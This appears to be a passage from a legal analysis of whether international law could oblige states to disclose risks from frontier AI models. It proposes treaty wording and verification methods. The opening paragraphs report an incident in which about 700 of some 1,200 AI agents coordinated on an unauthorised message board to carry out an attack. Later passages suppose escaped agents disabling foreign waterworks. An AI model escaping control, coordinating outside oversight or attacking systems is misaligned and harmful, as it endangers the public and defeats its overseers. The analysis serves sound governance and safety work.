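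The year's best risk information came from reports published after an accident. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack, explaining why the safeguards had failed and what OpenAI would change. Protect Democracy recounts that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

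Any government could read both documents about six weeks after the incident. They were probably more useful to a country worried about escaped agents than a few weeks of ordinary access to Fable would have been. They also show that a company can describe a failure in detail without handing over the model. However, OpenAI chose to publish and to invite the researchers, and a company with a more embarrassing accident might not.

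Almost none of this information came from the American government. It did not publish the results of its classified tests or its reasons for thinking Fable unsafe in June. It may have briefed close allies privately, which would be normal between intelligence services. Such briefings would depend on good relations with Washington, so a country with poor relations could face the same danger without being told about it.

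### Why the United States was not invoking article 14

A state invokes article 14 when it owes another state information about a risk but withholds part of it on a permitted ground. The United States never accepted that it owed any state such information. It regards the prevention articles as non-binding, and they may not cover AI models.

The foreign governments did not frame their requests in terms of a duty to inform other states of transboundary risk. The Commission negotiated with Anthropic, and Britain relied on voluntary arrangements with the companies. Protect Democracy, an American group, used an American law. The June directive was an export control, and the September request was about who could test a product first.

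These events are weak evidence about customary law because American officials spoke of security and policy, and did not claim a right under international law to keep risk information from other states. The October reversal also does not show that they recognised a duty to share it.

The events are better evidence of how a state of origin behaves when it has a valuable and possibly dangerous technology. In June the government barred all foreign citizens, including those of its closest allies, from access and gave the company hardly any reasons. In the records case, it cited both national security and commercial secrecy to withhold whole documents. If the United States accepted a duty to inform worded like article 14, its officials would probably take the same approach at first.

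A treaty might change how the American government responds to foreign requests. In 2026 it could restrict access without breaking any promise to another state, but if it refused a request under a treaty, other states might withhold similar information in return. Officials were also willing to reconsider restrictions without a treaty, since the June directive lasted 18 days and the September request apparently not much longer. This record covers only a few months under one administration and mostly concerns models with strong hacking abilities, so it is not enough to predict how the government would treat a request for, say, the results of a biological safety test.

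## Whether the exceptions would empty a duty to disclose frontier AI

The 2026 disputes may have fallen outside the prevention articles, because the articles cover only activities that risk significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". If training an AI model is not such an activity, the state of origin has no duty under the articles to notify other states, so it needs no secrecy exception.

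### Whether the prevention articles cover AI

The International Law Commission used this phrase to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. According to its commentary, the harm must follow from the physical nature of the activity, "in response to a natural law", and not from a later policy decision. In the commentary's example, a state stores weapons. Storing them does not mean that the state will use them in a war, so the articles do not cover that possibility, but they do cover the risk that the weapons explode by accident.

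The example suggests a distinction between misuse of an AI model and accidents. Someone who uses a model to design a virus makes their own decision, as a government does when it goes to war. But the commentary mentions only policy decisions, so a criminal's decision may not count. An AI agent that escapes from a test and shuts down the pumps of a foreign waterworks is more like the exploding store, since nobody decided to attack the waterworks. Software has no explosive properties, as the state of origin could point out, but the agent runs on physical computers, acts through electrical signals and leaves a town without water. Damage to bank records or an election would be much harder to call physical.

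Training also has ordinary physical effects. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* applies the rules on transboundary harm to data centres, using data on 247 AI projects. The Espoo Convention lists thermal power stations, so a large one built to supply a data centre might need a cross-border assessment, from which other states would learn about the station's emissions but not about the model.

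The Commission's reasons for using general wording favour including AI. It declined to attach a list of dangerous activities because fast-changing technology would soon make it out of date, and because the risk usually depends on how and where people use a technology. It also said the articles can begin to apply to an activity that had seemed safe, for example when new scientific knowledge reveals a weakness. That reasoning fits AI models, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

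Identifying the state of origin can also be difficult. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any one jurisdiction. This is a serious problem once people have copied a model to servers around the world, but less so for a large training run, because a data centre has a fixed location and the commentary gives territory priority over other links. If a developer splits the run between two countries, both states have to comply.

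Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, apply two duties from customary law to AI. A state must not knowingly let people use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights, and it must take care to prevent significant harm across borders. Coco and Dias accept that the Commission's articles concern only physical effects, but argue that custom also covers some non-physical harm. Their evidence includes claims for lost revenue after a boundary change, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating people. They conclude that a state could be liable if it allowed AI-enabled disinformation campaigns against another country.

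The evidence for such a broad conclusion is weak. Anxiety about radiation and the cost of moving people both result from a physical danger, so they provide little evidence of how the law treats disinformation. Coco and Dias argue that a state breaches either duty only once harm has occurred, so a state that never received a warning could complain only after the harm.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together require states to regulate AI, because it might cause human extinction. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay in preventing serious or irreversible harm. Their best authority on information is the law of the sea tribunal's 2001 order about Sellafield, which found that "prudence and caution" required Britain and Ireland to exchange information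 about risks, but that order applied a treaty on the sea to a plutonium plant. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to prove that their models are safe, although they acknowledge that the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in the Pulp Mills case.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow developers to build AI agents on their territory. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, deals mainly with compensating victims in other countries, but points out that catastrophic harm from AI would exceed any single state's capacity to remedy it. This is a good reason to require advance warnings.

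The prevention articles therefore probably cover AI accidents that could cause physical damage abroad. They may not cover deliberate misuse, and they probably do not cover purely financial or political harm. A government that wanted to avoid notifying other states could make a credible argument on each point, so an AI treaty would have to settle them explicitly.

### A notification about one training run

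Suppose states accepted a duty like article 8 for frontier AI models. A company plans to train a model using about 10^27 computing operations, and expects it to be much better than earlier models at finding software flaws and planning biological experiments. Its government concludes that the model could cause significant harm abroad. The government must then send other states its assessment and the technical information behind it.

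Almost every country could be a state likely to be affected. Where information concerns many states, the commentary on article 12 suggests exchanging it through international organisations. The first notification would contain no test results for the new model, because the model would not exist yet, but the state of origin could send results from earlier models and the company's forecasts. The duty to share "available" information extends to data that become available later, so the state would have to send the new model's results once it had them.

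The table applies three secrecy clauses to this notification. The Espoo Convention does not list AI training, so its column shows only how article 2(8) would work if an AI treaty copied it. The last clause is invented, but based partly on the Cartagena and Rotterdam treaties. It lists information that may not be treated as confidential: a general description of the model, the approximate computing power, a summary of the risk assessment, basic facts about incidents, and emergency plans. The final column gives what the state of origin would still owe under article 14. Under article 2(8), it would owe only the information that its national law does not protect.

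| Item | May the state withhold it under article 14? | Under Espoo article 2(8)? | Under a clause with a non-confidential list? | What remains owed under article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | What harm a thief could do with them |
| Architecture and code | Yes, if secret | Yes, if national law protects them | Yes | The general type of model |
| Training data | Yes, if the selection is secret | Yes, if national law protects them | Yes, beyond a general description | Whether the data include dangerous material, such as research on viruses |
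| Computing power used | The exact figure, perhaps | Yes, if national law protects it | Only the exact figure | An approximate figure |
| Dangerous-capability results | Test questions, methods and perhaps detailed scores | Yes, if classified or a trade secret | Everything except the summary | The type, extent and likelihood of harm |
| Safeguards | Details that would help someone bypass them | Yes, if national law protects them | The same details | What the safeguards should prevent, and whether a serious weakness remains |
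| Security measures | Most details | Yes, if national law protects them | Most details | How likely it is that someone could steal the weights |
| Incidents | Some technical details, but probably nothing in an emergency | Yes, if national law protects them | Only details beyond the basic facts | What happened, who is at risk and whether the danger continues |
| Emergency plans | Only parts that would help an attacker | Yes, if national law protects them | No | What other states should do and whom to contact |

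No clause in the table would force the company to hand over the weights. Other states do not need them for a warning, and giving copies to a hundred governments would greatly increase the risk of theft. The same is true of most of the code.

A company can disclose roughly how much computing power it used to train a model without revealing much to competitors, although the exact figure might help them work out how efficiently it trains its models. A company that publishes a transparency report on a frontier model under California's SB 53 has already revealed that training took more than 10^26 operations. But the figure is less useful than the quantity of chemicals in a tank, because it only roughly predicts what a model can do.

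Incidents are a harder case. If an agent has escaped, other governments need to know when it happened, which systems it entered, which software flaw it used, whether it is still running and how to stop it. Telling every government about an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, but keeping it secret leaves the software's users, such as hospitals, exposed. The state of origin could disclose the flaw first to the software's maker and the organisations under attack, and then to other states as soon as a repair is available. A duty to inform "without delay" may not allow this sequence, so a treaty should provide for it.

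The row on dangerous-capability results is the most contentious, because the other state most needs these results and the state of origin most wants to protect them.

### How the exceptions could swallow the duty

A government that wanted to disclose almost nothing could begin with article 14's intellectual property ground, which has no threshold. Code and test questions are normally copyrighted, and a company can claim its selection of training data as a trade secret. A narrower reading would be more sensible, but the government would apply its own reading first.

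A state could invoke national security to withhold the results of capability tests. A pesticide plant's owner can warn people about a toxic cloud without revealing how the pesticide is made, but a warning about an AI model can itself be sensitive. If a government announces that a model can break into a common type of hospital software, hospitals can prepare, but criminals also learn which model to steal. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, notes that leaked results could point hostile researchers in directions they had not considered promising. Criminals could also use the special methods that testers need to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

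The results also matter to intelligence agencies, because a state that knows a model built by one of its companies can find unknown flaws in foreign software may want to exploit those flaws before other countries repair them. Such information could be "vital" to its national security in the sense of article 14, even though withholding it leaves other countries in danger.

The state of origin also decides first whether an exception applies, and other states can do little to check its decision, because a dangerous ability inside an unreleased model leaves no trace abroad. Setting up a fact-finding commission under article 19 could take nine months or more. By then the company may have released the model and trained its successor.

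Once all these exceptions are applied, the state of origin would owe only a general description of the risk, such as "advanced models could assist with cyberattacks and biological threats". That is true of many models already on sale, and no government could act on it.

### What the state of origin would still have to disclose

That sentence would not meet the residual duty, because even the Commission's minimum description must concern the activity in question. The state of origin would have to say, for example, that an attacker with little training could probably use the imagined model to disable an unprotected water utility, and that the model's safeguards stop most but not all such attempts. The state could leave out the test questions and the names of vulnerable products.

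Other states could also ask what a vague warning means. The commentary on article 9 allows a state to request consultations just to clarify ambiguities in a notification, and article 14 is not an exception to the duty to consult. The state of origin might still refuse to answer particular questions, but it would have to refuse each one separately and in good faith.

Publication limits the exceptions further, because published information is no longer secret. Developers commonly release system cards with results on cyberattacks and biological risks, and California, New York and the EU require some disclosure. If one company publishes a summary of its biological tests, its government will find it hard to argue that a similar summary from a competitor would endanger national security. But companies often publish this information when they release the model, which leaves other states no time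 to prepare, and it may not cover models used only internally. Publication therefore suggests that governments could disclose such facts safely, but it is weaker evidence that a duty to disclose them is unnecessary.

The state of origin could also limit the risk of leaks by informing only a few officials in each country. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement within one country. A government that authorised an autonomous cyber weapon would have 72 hours to notify a small legislative committee with security clearance. The notice would identify the intended targets and foreseeable collateral effects, but leave out the underlying classified evidence. The committee could question the technical staff in private, and the public would receive a redacted summary.

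The private questioning is worth copying. Malik and colleagues argue that officials can easily write a misleading summary but find it harder to keep a false story consistent under detailed questioning. They say they know of no direct test of this idea in bodies that oversee secret operations.

Their survey of existing oversight bodies in six democracies found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today, because the laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude ongoing operations. If a government may not brief its own legislators, it is unlikely to have legal authority to brief foreign officials. A state that accepted a duty to notify would probably have to change its secrecy laws.

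### What AI safety institutes would share

Thurnherr's proposal helps show how much friendly governments might disclose to each other. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and these formed an international network in 2024. Thurnherr considers what the British and American institutes should share with the others. Under the proposal, most decisions depend on whether the information may belong to a company and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security.

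| Tier | Examples | Value to a state likely to be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for tests and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Helps it test models itself, but does not warn it about any particular model |
| Decide case by case | Test results after release, risk estimates, forecasts, early research, detailed test methods | Shows what a model that people already use can do |
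| Do not share with the whole network by default | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, weights and other proprietary information | Could warn it in time to prepare |

Most of the information that article 8 is meant to provide falls in the last tier. This supports the view that secrecy would empty the duty, especially because Thurnherr was writing about cooperation between friendly institutes. A government would be even more reluctant to send early test results to a rival.

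However, Thurnherr considered what the two institutes would have an interest in sharing, not what they might owe to countries in danger. One of the main reasons for withholding early results is that companies might stop cooperating, and Thurnherr accepts that this reason would weaken if the institutes could compel companies to hand over information. A treaty that obliged states to collect the results would therefore remove part of the case for secrecy, though the fear of leaks to rivals and criminals would remain.

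Thurnherr also recommends finer categories and suggests that the network might receive less detailed reports of cyber incidents. The same approach could work for early test results. An institute could keep the full report in the last tier while telling the network that a forthcoming model had crossed an agreed danger threshold for cyberattacks. That would give hospitals and utilities in other countries a few weeks to repair their most exposed systems.

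Article 14 would probably let the state of origin withhold most of what a foreign expert needs to check a warning, but not the warning itself, so the duty would be weakened but not empty. Under a clause like Espoo's article 2(8), a state could classify even the warning, and the duty might well be empty.

### Proving facts about a model without revealing it

If other states cannot see the evidence, they need another reason to believe a warning or, more importantly, a reassurance. One possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which hides the weights but prevents the company from secretly substituting another model later.

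*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three kinds of proof. The first shows that a given model produced a given output, which could establish that the model a company tested is the one it later put on sale. The second shows that the company carried out each step of training on the data it had committed to. The third shows only that the training had a certain property, such as that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor has chosen. The work this third proof requires does not grow with the number of training steps, which is a great advantage for a run that lasts months.

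These methods are not ready for frontier models. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that proving the outputs of such models costs orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable, and that none of the four vendors it studied offers these proofs as a product. Proofs of training are harder still, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), because training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and requires far more calculation. Researchers have audited smaller models, such as the image-recognition model MobileNet v2, with a tool called ZKAUDIT. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), ZKAUDIT can, for example, check for copyrighted training data without revealing the data or the weights.

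More efficient proofs would not solve the whole problem. Some calculations depend on something outside the computer, such as human judgement or a physical experiment. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved, in a standard theoretical model, that zero-knowledge proofs cannot cover all such calculations, even if both sides have much more time than the calculation itself takes.

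Some of the most important capability tests are of this kind. To find out whether a model helps beginners grow a virus, researchers may have to watch beginners work in a laboratory. Chiesa and colleagues' result rules out a general method, but it does not rule out proofs for particular tests. For example, the researchers could sign their observations and the company could prove that it had calculated the final score from them correctly, although other states would still have to trust the researchers.

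A proof also cannot show that a test was good. The company might prove that its model failed all 500 questions about viruses, even if the questions were badly chosen or the testers did not try hard enough to get answers.

Physical checks can establish some simpler facts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months:

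- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much electricity the chips use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

The sensors could help confirm the approximate computing power in a notification, because the declared training run should account for the electricity used. Baker and colleagues think that a determined state could circumvent the checks based on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but they depend on staff being willing to talk or unable to lie convincingly. They are also among the few methods that could reveal a training run the state of origin never declared, which proofs about a declared model cannot do.

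Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Such inspections would be a form of managed access. A foreign expert could bring new test questions to a secure site, where staff would run them on the model. An assessor whom both governments trust could mark the answers. The expert would leave with the scores but not the weights, the code or the model's full answers, which might contain instructions for an attack.

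Letting an expert from another government examine the model seems the most practical option at present. It would let other states check a reassuring summary. British testers have already examined American models before release under voluntary arrangements. But the expert would need enough time and skill to find abilities that the company had missed. The state of origin would also learn from the expert's questions what the other government was worried about.

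### Wording for an AI duty

A treaty clause could combine a short non-confidential list with a narrower exception and a right to managed access:

1. The state of origin shall notify the designated authority of each state likely to be affected before a developer trains, uses internally or releases a frontier AI model that could cause significant harm abroad. This applies whether the harm would be physical or not, and whether it would result from an accident or from misuse.
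2. No state may withhold the following information on any ground:
   - a general description of the model and the approximate computing power used to train it;
   - the kinds of serious harm it could cause or help people to cause, with their likely extent and probability;
   - a summary of the relevant test results and the limits of the tests;
   - whether serious weaknesses remain in the safeguards or in the protection of the weights;
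   - for each serious incident, what happened, which systems are at risk and whether the danger continues;
   - emergency plans and a contact who is always available.
3. The state of origin may withhold other information only if disclosure would seriously damage its national security or reveal a valuable industrial secret, and only if that damage outweighs the other state's need to know. Intellectual property is not a separate ground. Nothing in this article requires a state to disclose model weights or source code.
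4. A state that withholds information shall, within fourteen days, name the ground, briefly explain it, and offer another way to check the relevant fact, such as managed access or review by an agreed expert.
5. If it offers no such alternative, other states may treat the refusal as evidence of risk, together with any other evidence.
6. States shall keep the information confidential and use it only to prevent or reduce harm. They may tell the public whatever people need to know to protect themselves.

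The first paragraph avoids the argument about physical consequences. It also specifies when the duty arises, because article 8 assumes that the government must authorise the activity, and a state might not require a licence to train a model. The third removes the intellectual property loophole and adds the weighing of interests that the Aarhus Convention requires. The fifth follows a suggestion by Baker and colleagues that states could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, but it also requires other evidence.

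The main drawback of this wording is that the few countries that host companies training frontier models may not sign it, and a treaty without them would achieve little. The second paragraph would require a government to warn even its rivals that a model was unusually good at cyberattacks. A government that hoped to use the model for espionage would probably refuse.

An exception for military models would make the treaty easier to accept. The drafters of the nuclear accident convention made a similar compromise when they left out weapons. But a government can use the same AI model for civilian and military work, and could escape the duty by giving the army a copy. A better compromise would let states keep secret how their armed forces use a model, but require them to disclose the risk that it could escape or be stolen.

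Disclosure would also increase the risk of leaks, because spies would target summaries of the most dangerous models held by dozens of governments. States could reduce this risk by sending the details to one international body, which would pass on only what each country needs to protect itself. But that body would be an even more attractive target, and poorer countries would depend on its judgement.

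The wording might discourage testing, because a company that expects its government to share bad results has a reason not to look for them. The treaty would therefore need minimum testing requirements, which would take companies time and money to meet. States would often have to revise both these requirements and the list in the second paragraph, since new kinds of danger will appear.

The duty would also cause delay, and Article 8's six-month reply period is far too long for an industry that releases new models so often. Thirty days might be acceptable before a release, with no wait before training starts. That would give other countries time to fix some of their software, but little time to negotiate about the model.

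If states could not agree on all these items, they could begin with the ones on incidents and emergency contacts. A government reveals little by reporting an escaped AI agent that its victims will probably notice anyway. A treaty limited to these items would be much easier to negotiate, but other states would get their first warning only after an agent had escaped.
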